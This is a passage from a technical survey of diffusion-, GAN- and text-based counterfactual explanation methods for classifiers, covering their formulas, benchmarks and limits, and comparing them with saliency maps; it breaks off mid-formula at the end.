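The inner runs are avoidable because the diffusion model predicts the noise in $x_t$ anyway. Subtracting the predicted noise $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ gives an estimate of the clean image straight away:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar a_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar a_t}}$$

Suppose $\bar a_t=0.64$, a pixel in the noisy image has the value 0.7, and the model predicts noise of 0.5. The estimate for the clean pixel is then $(0.7-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=0.5$.

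Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, shows that for a perfectly trained model, this estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability. When there is little noise, these images are nearly identical and the estimate is sharp, but as the noise increases, they differ more and their average becomes blurry. For example, if the noise hides whether a mouth is smiling, the estimate shows something between a smile and a straight face.

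Weng and colleagues built this estimate into DiME to make FastDiME, which took 46 minutes for the 1,000 faces, about a sixteenth of DiME's time. Their headline twentyfold speedup is for a version that omits the mask used to keep most of the original photograph unchanged. They argue that the average also makes guidance steadier, because DiME computes each gradient from a single random picture. FastDiME flipped 99.0% of decisions about smiling, against 97.2% for DiME, but its pictures were slightly less realistic, with an FID of 4.18 against 3.17.

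Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, found a much larger drop in performance. When they replaced DiME's nested denoising with the one-step estimate and added no mask, the FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76 and the flip rate fell from 97.2% to 55.2%. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100% but left the FID at 15.94, with visible artefacts. FastDiME's mask may explain much of the difference between the two studies. It copies the unchanged parts of the original into the clean estimate during the second half of the process, so the classifier receives a less blurred image.

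Weng and colleagues report another weakness of guided methods in general. The intermediate images look unlike the classifier's training data, and a fragile classifier may assign them to the target class too early. Guidance then stops before anything meaningful in the image has changed. They attribute most of their failures to this problem.

### Keeping adversarial changes out

A clean estimate of the image does not make the gradient meaningful. Augustin and colleagues tried guidance with the one-step estimate on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Despite the diffusion model, the results were adversarial examples, images that had hardly changed but that the classifier now assigned to the target class.

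Their method, DVCE, gets help from a second classifier that has been hardened against adversarial examples. Such robust classifiers are less accurate, but their gradients tend to point to changes that people can see. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ that of the robust one. DVCE follows $w$ if the angle between them is at most $\alpha$. Otherwise it takes the closest direction to $w$ that is still within $\alpha$ of $v$:

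$$u=\cos(\alpha)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin(\alpha)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. The allowed directions form a cone around $v$, so this method is called cone projection. If $\alpha$ is below 90 degrees, a small enough step raises the target score of the classifier under study. DVCE also rescales the gradients to a standard length, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

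The picture may still reflect the wrong classifier. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) argues that when the two gradients differ a lot, DVCE relies mainly on the robust one. The formula doesn't quite support this, because even at an angle of 30 degrees, for example, most of $u$ lies along $v$. But if $v$ is mostly meaningless noise, which the diffusion model removes, the changes that remain visible may come mostly from $w$. Suppose the robust classifier judges smiles by the mouth, while the one under study relies on the copyright tag. The counterfactual could then show a changed mouth as well as a missing tag, and a viewer would probably think the mouth was the reason for the decision.

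*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proposes LDCE, a method that does not need the robust classifier. It starts from a large diffusion model that can generate images for a given class or text. The difference between this model's noise predictions with and without the class shows which changes it associates with that class, so the model contains an implicit classifier. LDCE compares the gradient of the classifier under study with that of the implicit classifier and keeps the changes on which they agree, which the paper calls consensus guidance. This blocks much of the adversarial noise, but it could also block a shortcut that the classifier relies on. A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to associate copyright tags with smiling, for example, so LDCE might discard the change that would explain the decision. Augustin and colleagues avoid this risk by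 using a diffusion model that has no class information.

LDCE works in a latent space, a compressed representation of the image from which a decoder can restore the full picture. Compression reduces the computation needed but does not prevent adversarial changes. When the search followed the gradient in the latent space without a diffusion model, the changes were again imperceptible.

### An attack through the diffusion model

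Instead of correcting the gradient with a second classifier, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, send it back through the denoising steps. Their method, ACE, is an adversarial attack with the diffusion model placed in front of the classifier. Let $F_\tau$ be a filter that adds a little noise to an image, up to step $\tau$, and then removes it. ACE searches for an image $x'$ that solves

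$$\min_{x'}\;L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x');\,y\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

where $y$ is the target class and $d$ measures the distance from the original. An invisible pattern of pixel changes does not lower this loss, because the filter wipes it out before the image reaches the classifier. Only changes that survive the filter count, and these tend to be visible ones, such as a raised cheek. The filter uses just 5 of 50 steps, so sending the gradient through it is affordable. The attack itself takes 50 steps.

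The filter can disturb details unrelated to the decision, such as the hair. ACE therefore compares the result with the original, marks the areas that changed most, and uses inpainting to restore everything else. The classifier does not guide this stage, so the decision can flip back. Jeanneret and colleagues report a flip rate of 99.35% for one version of ACE on perceived age, but Weng and colleagues measured 77.5% for the same version. ACE also aims only to cross the decision boundary, and an image that has barely crossed it is easy to push back. FastDiME continues to raise the probability of the target class after the crossing.

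Jeanneret and colleagues also tested the counterfactuals' suggestions on real people. Many of the pictures that changed "young" to "old" contained a frown, so they photographed someone with and without a frown, and the classifier's answer changed as predicted. The pictures for "smiling" suggested that high cheekbones and red cheeks mattered. The classifier did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident. This is good evidence that the changes also affect the classifier on real photographs, but they show only a handful, too few to tell how often such suggestions hold.

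### A smoother copy of the classifier

A classifier's output can have small accidental dips, even among realistic images. To avoid them, Bender and colleagues' method, SCE, searches on a smoother copy of the classifier, which should follow only the original's broad trends. To make the copy, they train a second network to reproduce the original's outputs, including those for adversarially altered images and blends of two photographs. They also soften the target labels and replace the sharp-cornered functions inside the network with smoother ones.

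SCE sends the gradient of this copy back through the diffusion model, as ACE does with the original classifier. It also restores unaffected parts of the photograph after every step instead of once at the end. The search stops only when the original classifier's decision changes, so a finished counterfactual always changes that decision. However, the visible change may not reflect what the original classifier relies on, because the copy's gradient guided the search. The dips are also real features of the classifier and can cause mistakes, so an explanation that smooths them away describes the classifier's general behaviour better than its behaviour on one unusual photograph.

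One counterfactual also gives only one reason. If a classifier relies on a hat, a bow tie and the background, a counterfactual that removes the bow tie doesn't reveal the other two. With earlier methods, the only way to look for another reason was to run them again with different random noise. Jeanneret and colleagues measured how much the results of repeated runs differed and obtained 0.213 for DiME and 0.110 for ACE, where higher means more varied. But part of DiME's variety came from irrelevant changes to the background. SCE forces a difference by locking what it has already changed, both in the image and in the latent space. If the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the second must keep the bow tie and might remove the hat. SCE rarely finds more than one or two distinct counterfactuals for a photograph. It then groups the results from the whole dataset by direction and ranks the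 groups, which helps to separate a general pattern in the classifier's decisions from a one-off.

### Without access to gradients

The diffusion methods described so far need the classifier's own gradient, except for SCE, which uses the gradient of its copy of the classifier. A commercial system that only returns answers does not provide its gradient. TiME, which Jeanneret and colleagues published in 2024, treats the classifier as a black box. It builds on textual inversion, which Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues describe in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. A text-to-image model represents each word as a vector, and textual inversion creates a new "word" by adjusting a vector until the model uses it to reproduce a given group of images. If the images are grouped by the classifier's answers, each group's new word captures what its images have in common. Replacing the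 first group's word with the second's then turns a picture from the first group into one that resembles the second.

TiME is less precise than following a gradient. In the results Guo and colleagues collected, it flipped 97.1% of decisions about smiling in high-quality face photographs and 89.9% of those about age. But a face recognition program matched the person in only 79.3% of the age pictures, compared with at least 95% for DiME and ACE. On street scenes, where a classifier had to choose between driving on and slowing down, TiME flipped 81.8% of decisions, against 99.9% for ACE. Its pictures may also include changes that the classifier doesn't use, because the new words capture whatever the images in a group share.

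*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) introduces C-VCE, which builds the classifier into the diffusion model instead of using an external one. A layer in the middle of the network predicts which named concepts are present in the image. The network uses these concepts both to classify the image and to remove noise, so a user can switch a concept on or off and see the new picture and the new decision. The paper presents this as a remedy for methods that need a classifier able to handle noisy images, although DiME and DVCE had already removed that need. The real advantage is that the concepts behind a decision are named from the start. However, C-VCE explains its own classifier, so it is more useful for designing a new system than for examining an existing one.

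### Ready-made generators and higher resolution

Most of these methods need a diffusion model trained on images like the ones under study. That takes time, and the results are often small: many of the face experiments used pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, use a large pretrained image generator instead and reach 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Their method keeps SCE's smooth copy but works in the generator's latent space and uses a one-step estimate like FastDiME's. Many newer generators use rectified flow, which moves between noise and image in a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\varepsilon$. The network predicts the velocity $v_\theta$ along this line, so the clean estimate is simply

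$$\hat z=z_t-t\,v_\theta(z_t,t)$$

The decoder turns $\hat z$ into an image, and the smooth copy of the classifier supplies the gradient. The method still requires distilling a new copy for each classifier, which takes the classifier's outputs for many images.

As with inpainting, the explanation depends on the generator's training data. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator that has learned an accidental correlation may change other features along with the shortcut, such as the mouth when it changes the copyright tag. A generator trained on a broad range of pictures is less likely to have learned that correlation, but it may be worse at generating specialised images such as X-rays.

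| Method | Generator | Needed from the classifier | Protection against adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | GAN trained with the classifier | Outputs and gradients for training | Search limited to style coordinates |
| DiME, FastDiME | Diffusion model for the dataset | Gradients | Guided denoising |
| DVCE | Diffusion model for the dataset | Gradients | Second, robust classifier |
| ACE | Diffusion model for the dataset | Gradients | Gradient passes through the diffusion model |
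| LDCE | Pretrained latent diffusion model | Gradients | Agreement with the generator's implicit classifier |
| TiME | Pretrained text-to-image model | Answers only | Change made through learned words |
| SCE | Diffusion model for the dataset | Outputs to train a copy | Smooth copy, and gradient through the diffusion model |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | Pretrained generator | Outputs to train a copy | Smooth copy and latent space |

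### Staying at one noise level

*FiRe* is the quickest of these methods. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that gradual denoising makes edits hard to control. Early on, there is so much noise that a change can affect the whole picture, and near the end there is too little to change anything important. FiRe instead adds a moderate amount of noise once and stays at that level. It repeatedly adjusts the same noisy image, and after each adjustment a network trained to denoise in a single step produces a clean picture for the classifier to evaluate. This avoids DiME's long inner runs and the blur of FastDiME's estimate.

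FiRe also adapts the strength of each adjustment to the classifier's current answer. Apart from the first, the $k$-th of up to $K$ adjustments has the strength

$$\eta_k=\eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\left[\frac{P-p}{P}\right]_+$$

where $p$ is the current probability of the target class, $P$ is the probability at which the search stops, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With $P=0.9$, a picture at $p=0.6$ gets a third of the push it would get at $p=0$. Difficult photographs therefore receive stronger pushes as the search goes on, while easy ones stop before they change more than necessary. Zeng and colleagues produced 1,000 face counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, less than half a second each. They tested it on faces and chest X-rays, always with two classes.

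### Why many classes are harder

Methods that work on faces have not automatically worked on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Guo and colleagues collected flip rates for three pairs of similar animals, partly from other papers. A sorrel is a reddish-brown horse. The two versions of ACE measure distance differently, and the two versions of LDCE guide the generator either by class or by text.

| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
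|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 14% | 20% | 18% |
| ACE, two versions | 47% and 81% | 85% and 97% | 77% and 95% |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| LDCE, two versions | 88% and 81% | 99% and 99% | 100% and 98% |

DiME changed its pictures a great deal without reaching the target class. On a similarity scale where ACE scored between 0.78 and 0.92, DiME scored between 0.11 and 0.44. Poor settings may explain some of this failure. When Jeanneret and colleagues first ran DiME on larger face photographs, it flipped only 41% of decisions, and a stronger loss raised this to 97%. RCSB and MaskDiME, newer methods that confine the edit to part of the image, flipped between 94.7% and 100% of decisions on the same three pairs, so a method can flip decisions even when the classifier has many classes.

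A method can also have a high flip rate and still produce poor images. LDCE's class-guided version flipped the classifier's decision on 99% of the cat images, but its FID was 102.7, much worse than the 46.6 for DVCE, which flipped almost as many. The table also covers only pairs of animals chosen because they look alike. Jeanneret and colleagues note that ImageNet classifiers also use the surroundings, and conclude that it is unsound to choose a target class without knowing anything about the image. Adding stripes to a horse in a stable may not be enough to make a classifier call it a zebra, and a search limited to small changes may never alter the image enough.

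## Using saliency to limit where the generator edits

A search for a counterfactual can also change too much of the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a jay. A recent method edited the photograph so that the classifier labeled it as a bulbul, another bird. The result looked realistic and close to the original, but the method had altered the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have flipped the decision, though a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will probably attribute the flip to the feathers.

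The remedy is to let the generative model change only one part of the input, called the edit region. For the jay, Sobieski and colleagues made one counterfactual that changed only the head and another that changed only the body. Each counterfactual is identical to the original outside its edit region, so the new decision must come from the change inside it. Someone still has to choose the region, and a saliency map is an obvious candidate because it marks the places that mattered to the decision. The generative model can then show what would have to change in those places to alter the decision.

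### Choosing the region in advance

RCSB, a method by Sobieski and colleagues, first computes an Integrated Gradients map for the class that the classifier chose. The highest-scoring pixels are scattered over the image, so they make a poor edit region on their own. RCSB therefore divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute scores in each cell, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the area. For a photograph of a squirrel, cells of 16 by 16 pixels and a share of 5% gave a region that covered only the squirrel's head. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, that share is about 13 of the 256 cells. Cells of 4 by 4 pixels and a share of 10% did best in the paper's benchmark.

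The next stage is inpainting with an extra condition. Let $x^*$ be the original photograph, $y$ the target class and $R$ a mask that equals 1 inside the edit region and 0 outside. RCSB draws an image from the distribution

$$p\big(x\;\big|\;\arg\max_{y'}f(y'\mid x)=y,\;\;(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x^*\big)$$

The first condition requires the classifier to choose the target class, and the second keeps every pixel outside the region as it was.

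An ordinary diffusion model works on images that are noisy all over, which gives the classifier little to recognise. RCSB instead uses a Schrödinger bridge, a generative model that learns from pairs of masked and complete photographs. The noise is only in the hole, so the classifier can use the surroundings from the start. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fill the region with a blend of its original content and random noise. More original content means a subtler edit.
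2. Estimate the finished picture in one step, as FastDiME does.
3. Compute the gradient of the target class's log-probability for this estimate. Smooth it over successive steps, because it fluctuates a lot, and divide it by the length of the first gradient.
4. Shift the picture along this gradient, remove a little noise, and return to step 2, for 100 rounds in all.

RCSB needs no penalty for distance from the original, because the border of the region and the blend in the first step already limit the change. On photographs of zebras and sorrels, it reached an FID of 8.0, against 33.1 for DVCE. This comparison favors RCSB, since leaving most pixels untouched in itself improves FID. A stricter version, sFID, compares counterfactuals from one part of the dataset with real photographs from another. RCSB still did much better on sFID, with 16.2 against 43.9.

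The user can also choose the region to edit. Sobieski and colleagues used a program that outlines whatever object a user names. In a photograph of lemons among other fruit, they confined the edit to the lemons, and making these more orange changed the classifier's answer from "lemon" to "orange". In a photograph of a volcano and a seashore, which the classifier had labelled "volcano", they confined the edit to the shore. The edit made the water a lighter blue and added stones, which changed the answer to "seashore". Choosing the region lets users test a part of the image they already have a question about, while a saliency map can point them to a part they had not thought of.

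### Moving the region during the edit

A region chosen in advance may not match the area the edit needs to change. For example, adding a smile can change more of the face than the part that scored highest in the original, unsmiling image. MaskDiME (Guo et al.) therefore recomputes the region at every denoising step. It keeps DiME's loss but estimates the clean image in one step, strengthens the guidance and adds two masks.

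At each step, the program takes the current estimate of the clean image and computes the gradient of the classification loss. It ranks the pixels by the size of this gradient, averaged over the colour channels. The wider mask $M^z$ contains the top 5% of pixels for smiles and the top 10% for other tasks. The narrower mask $M^x$ usually keeps the top half of those. The program also widens both masks slightly to close gaps. The wider mask controls the noisy image $z$:

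$$z_{t-1}=M^z_t\odot z^{\text{guided}}_{t-1}+(1-M^z_t)\odot z^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

Inside the mask, the image follows guided denoising. Outside, it is the original photograph with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The program then estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$ and restores the original $x$ outside the narrower mask:

$$x_{t-1}=M^x_t\odot\hat x_0+(1-M^x_t)\odot x$$

The classifier receives this picture in the next step. As the face approaches the target class, the classification gradient weakens, and the parts of the loss that pull the picture back towards the original start to dominate. The second mask is narrower so that it restores more of the original, which counteracts this effect.

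Guo and colleagues tested the masks on edits that added or removed a smile from faces. Strong guidance alone gave an FID of 15.94. A fixed mask lowered it to 4.21, and the adaptive masks lowered it to 0.71. The masks therefore made the pictures far more realistic while barely lowering the flip rate, which was at least 99.7% in every case. Making the second mask narrower than the first did not change the FID, but it improved a measure of how quickly the decision shifts as a program copies the changed pixels into the original, starting with the most changed.

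The FID results need the same caution as those for RCSB, because most of each picture is the original photograph. MaskDiME's FID is less than a quarter of DiME's (0.71 against 3.17), but its sFID is only about a third lower (3.29 against 4.89). The ablation does not include sFID, so we can't tell how much of the gap between fixed and adaptive masks would remain under that stricter measure.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the moving region in latent space, where generation takes less compute. At each of 20 steps, it computes a Grad-CAM map for the target class and keeps the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. It then keeps only the largest connected patch and widens it by a few pixels. Using the first region throughout lowered the flip rate for smiles from 99.6% to 93.7% and raised the FID from 2.18 to 3.40. So moving the region also helps to flip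 the decision in CLEAR, which it hardly did in MaskDiME.

Editing in latent space slightly alters even the parts of the picture that were meant to stay the same, because the decoder redraws the whole picture. CLEAR therefore pastes the original pixels back outside the final region. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* describes an earlier method that also takes its region from a saliency map. According to Zeng and colleagues, that method has to fine-tune the decoder for every photograph to protect the background. The earlier paper argues for fixing the region first because ACE, which chooses its region after the attack, keeps the wrong area if an irrelevant one changed most.

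CLEAR also deals with conflicts between the classifier and the generator. Let $v$ be the direction in which the generator is moving the latent image and $u$ the direction in which the classifier's gradient pushes it. If they oppose each other, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ along the line of $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and weakens only the first:

$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

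CLEAR removes about a third of the opposing part at 100 degrees, where $\cos(u,v)$ is about −0.17, and all of it at 120 degrees or more. Keeping all of the opposing part raised the FID to 4.47, and always removing it lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. In practice, CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of it. This is reassuring for anyone looking for shortcuts, since the classifier may respond to a change that is unnatural under the generator.

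### A penalty instead of a border

The map can also influence the edit without a hard border. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, give a GAN the photograph together with its Grad-CAM map $s$, scaled from 0 to 1, and penalise changes to pixels with low scores:

$$L_{\text{fuse}}=\big\|(x-x')\odot(1-s)\big\|_1$$

SAFE penalizes a change to a pixel with a saliency score of 0.9 by a tenth of the change's size, and the same change at a score of 0.1 by nine tenths. In tests on a classifier that labels street scenes as "drive on" or "stop", SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, while the GAN it builds on flipped 55.1%.

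Part of this gain may come from editing more, because the average change per pixel also rose, from 0.009 to 0.021. The map also does not always solve the problem of the jay and the bulbul. To change one decision from "stop" to "go", SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow car and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. All three are sensible reasons to stop or go, but nobody can tell from the picture which of these edits were needed to change the decision.

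### The same procedure for text

For text, the generative model rewrites words instead of pixels. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) explains why a classifier gave one answer rather than a particular alternative. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks how Ann will travel, and the classifier answers "by train" because a letter mentions meeting her at the train station. To get the answer "on foot", MiCE rewrites the passage so that the writer meets Ann at her home on foot. A different alternative, such as "by car", would require a different edit.

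MiCE first trains an editor, a version of the language model T5. For each training text, it computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each word's vector and adds up the absolute values in that gradient. It hides the 20% to 55% of words with the highest totals and trains the editor to restore them from the remaining text and the label. This teaches the editor to write words that suit a given label.

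To explain a decision, MiCE hides the highest-ranked words again but gives the editor the alternative label. Hiding too few words leaves the label unchanged, while hiding too many makes the edit larger than necessary, so MiCE runs a binary search between 0% and 55% to find how many to hide. For example, if hiding 27.5% of the words changes the label, the search can try about 14% next, and if not, about 41%. At each of four levels, the editor generates 15 versions and the classifier classifies them. If none changes the label, MiCE edits the three best further, for up to three rounds.

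Ross and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen words, so we can measure how much ranking words by gradient helps. The edit size below is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the original length.

| Task | Flip rate: gradient | Flip rate: random | Edit size: gradient | Edit size: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
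| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

For film reviews, choosing words by gradient rather than at random makes little or no difference to the flip rate, but the edits are smaller, which shows that the gradient finds better places to change. The labels also help keep edits small. When Ross and colleagues removed them from both the editor's training and the rewriting, the edits to film reviews grew to 36.9%, larger than with random words.

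Training the editor with labels also has a drawback. An editor trained on thousands of positive reviews learns how praise is usually worded, whether or not the classifier relies on that wording. It may replace six words when replacing one would have changed the classifier's prediction. MiCE limits this by searching for the smallest share of words it can replace to change the prediction, but it replaces the words in each attempt at once, without testing each one separately.

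### From a counterfactual back to a heatmap

A counterfactual can also produce a saliency map. The simplest way is to subtract it from the original photograph and display the difference. However, a generator rarely reproduces a photograph exactly, so the map also shows its small drawing errors. Charachon, Cournède and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Conditional Generative Models in a General Explanation Framework of Classifier Decisions*, avoid this by subtracting one generated image from another. A generator $g$ turns an image that the classifier labels "diseased" into one that it labels "healthy". Applied a second time, the same generator has to return something close to the original, which the classifier labels "diseased" again. The map is

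$$E(x)=\big|\,g(g(x))-g(x)\,\big|$$

Both images have passed through the same generator, so their shared errors cancel out. A second generator does the same for images that start out as "healthy".

Charachon and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with pneumonia and brain scans with tumours, on which experts had marked the diseased areas. The table shows how much the brightest parts of each map overlap with those areas, as a share of the area the two cover together.

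| Heatmap | Pneumonia, brightest 5% | Tumour, brightest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.136 | 0.238 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.138 | 0.173 |
| Original minus counterfactual | 0.236 | 0.406 |
| Difference of two generated images | 0.244 | 0.411 |

Cancelling errors contributes little, since simple subtraction does almost as well with the same generator. Most of the advantage over the older maps comes from the counterfactual itself. But agreement with experts makes a map plausible without showing that it is faithful. Training requires the "healthy" image to look like real images that the classifier labels healthy, which encourages the generator to remove every visible sign of a tumour, including signs that the classifier ignores. When Charachon and colleagues left the classifier out of the training of a similar generator, 74% of the altered X-rays and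 97% of the altered brain scans still received their original label. This shows that the classifier affects the edit, but not that every bright area in the map affects the classifier's decision.

A difference map still gives one number per place and so loses what the counterfactual had added. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, give one number per named property instead. They describe a photograph by a latent vector $z$ from which the generator $G$ can redraw it, and they follow the classifier's gradient in that space:

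$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the search stops when the classifier's output reaches a chosen value. There is no mask and no penalty for distance. To describe the result, they train a simple predictor $g_a$ for each attribute $a$ that the dataset has labels for, such as lipstick or a big nose. The score of an attribute is the change in its prediction between the original $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$, divided by the range of possible values:

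$$\phi_a=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\text{range}_a}$$

For a yes-or-no attribute the range is 1, so a fall in the predicted probability of lipstick from 0.9 to 0.2 gives lipstick a score of −0.7. Averaging such scores over 100 faces, with the signs adjusted for the direction of each flip, summarises the classifier's behaviour. For a classifier of perceived gender, lipstick and heavy make-up ranked highest.

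These scores cover only labelled attributes. In one counterfactual the hair became much shorter, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores missed the change and "wavy hair" served as a rough substitute. CelebA has no label for copyright tags either, so if the smile classifier relied on one, the picture could show the tag disappearing while the scores left it out. The scores also measure what changed in the picture, which is not always what changed the decision. If the generator has learned that lipstick and make-up go together, both get a high score even if the classifier uses only one.

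### What an edit region can hide

Restricting the edit makes a counterfactual easier to read, but a wrong map then hides the true cause. Suppose the smile classifier relies mostly on the tag and a little on the mouth, and the map marks only the mouth. The generator cannot edit the tag, so it has to flip the decision by exaggerating the change to the mouth, and the result looks like a convincing explanation. This could easily happen with RCSB if the tag's lettering is black, since Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses it. CLEAR can similarly hide a cause because it keeps only the largest connected patch. If the mouth and the tag both score highly, it drops the smaller patch.

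A classifier's decision can depend on a property of the whole image rather than one part of it. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that a penalty for changing many pixels rules out simple changes to the whole picture, such as different lighting. An edit region that covers 5% of the image rules them out completely. If a classifier has learned that photographs of one class are darker, RCSB and MaskDiME can only darken a patch. Choosing the size of the region therefore means assuming how much of the image the classifier's reason takes up. Zeng and colleagues could choose 5% for smiles and 30% for ImageNet because people know roughly how much of a picture a smile or a zebra takes up, but nobody knows this about an unexpected shortcut.

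The accuracy of a mask also depends on the quality of the gradient. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients on ImageNet, which has many classes, are noisy and spatially inconsistent, so MaskDiME's masks may be in the wrong position. On the three pairs of similar animals, MaskDiME's FID was between 32.5 and 37.4, compared with 8.0 to 23.0 for RCSB, which adds up many gradients and then sums them over cells. The two methods also use different generators, so the masks may explain only part of the difference.

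Locally constrained edits also tend to fit the correlations in the data less well. A measure called CD (Counterfactual Difference) checks whether the other attributes of a face change along with the target attribute in the way they do in the training data. Lower is better. These are the scores that Guo and colleagues report for CelebA:

| Method | Limit on the edit | CD, smile | CD, age |
|---|---|---|---|
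| ACE, L1 penalty | Region found after the attack | 1.73 | 2.94 |
| DiME | None | 2.30 | 3.27 |
| MaskDiME | Region from gradients at every step | 2.41 | 3.21 |
| RCSB | Region from Integrated Gradients | 2.78 | 3.63 |

The disadvantage does not appear in every comparison. MaskDiME does slightly worse than DiME on smiles and slightly better on age. In Guo and colleagues' test of the masks, strong guidance without a mask gave the worst CD, 4.20. Adding a fixed mask lowered it to 2.03, so a mask can also improve CD.

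A low CD is also probably not always desirable, because CD measures how natural the combination of attributes is, and a faithful explanation sometimes has to combine attributes unnaturally. If smiling people in the training data often wear make-up, a counterfactual that adds both a smile and make-up will score well. But if the classifier ignores make-up, adding only the smile gives a better explanation, even though it breaks the correlation. Similarly, if a classifier relies on the tag, the correct counterfactual removes the tag and leaves the smile alone, a combination that is unlikely in the training data.

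### Does a successful edit confirm the map?

When a generator edits only the region that a saliency map marked and the classifier changes its decision, that is weak evidence that the map was right, as Sobieski and colleagues' own experiments show. They repeated the zebra and sorrel task with 11 kinds of saliency map, each time editing the top 20% of the area. Using the same generator settings, they also tried irregular masks that covered between 10% and 20% of the area and that they had matched with the photographs at random.

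| Source of the edit region | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 98.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 96.5% |
| LIME | 88.4% |
| Random masks | 87.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 87.1% |
| Sliding patch | 86.0% |

Regions from Grad-CAM and the sliding patch did no better than random regions that were no larger. For the cats and for the cougars and cheetahs, random masks of this size flipped about 97% of decisions. With masks of 20% to 30%, the figure rose above 99%. A generator that follows the classifier's gradient can apparently flip a decision by editing almost any part of the picture. The ranking of the maps also differs from what other tests found. Guided Backpropagation beats Grad-CAM by nine percentage points, even though its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. This may be because its high scores are spread more finely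 over the picture, which gives the generator more places to edit. If so, the flip rate would depend more on how scattered a map is than on whether it is correct.

Even a convincing flip shows only that changing the region is enough to alter the decision. Sobieski and colleagues drew regions by hand on a photograph of a cat and found that giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring changed the classifier's prediction to "tiger". A saliency map that marked only the paws or only the snout would therefore have passed this test. Neither result shows why the classifier predicted "cat" for the original photograph.

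MaskDiME uses the classifier's gradient both to choose the region and to drive the change inside it, so the map and the edit are not independent either. If the gradient points to a meaningless weakness in the classifier, the mask will let the generator exploit that weakness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of CLEAR. The program copies the pixels outside its region from the original image, so their preservation does not show that the region was accurate.

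We can trust a saliency map more if it beats a control. In MiCE, choosing which words to edit by gradient flipped the classifier's decision on film reviews as often as choosing them at random, but with smaller edits. An equivalent test for images would shrink the marked region step by step and check whether edits inside it still flip the decision at sizes where random regions of similar shape fail. Another control is to edit everything except the marked region. If the decision flips just as easily, the map has not identified an especially important region. If a strong generator cannot flip the decision by editing inside the marked region, that suggests the map has missed something.

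An unconstrained counterfactual is better for checking a saliency map because its changes can fall anywhere. If they fall where a separately computed map is bright, the agreement is some evidence that the map is correct, though both may depend on the same gradients. Limiting edits to a region is more useful once the important region is known, to find out which of its properties the classifier responds to.

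## Producing an explanation in words

Viewers of a counterfactual have to compare two pictures and work out what changed, whereas a written explanation can name the property directly. But a written explanation doesn't have to pass any test comparable to the counterfactual's requirement of changing the classifier's decision. For example, "Because the corners of the mouth are raised" fits almost any smiling face, whichever classifier produced the label. What a written explanation can reveal about a classifier depends on the information the text generator received from that classifier.

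### Only the photograph and the label

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early generator that writes reasons for the classification of bird photographs. They wanted sentences that were true of the photograph and also specific to the class. "All black bird with a bright red eye" picks out a bronzed cowbird, for example, while "black" alone fits many species. The generator receives the photograph $x$ and the predicted class $c$, and writes one word $w_t$ at a time. Its training minimises

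$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{n,t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t},x,c)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tilde w}\big[R(\tilde w)\big]$$

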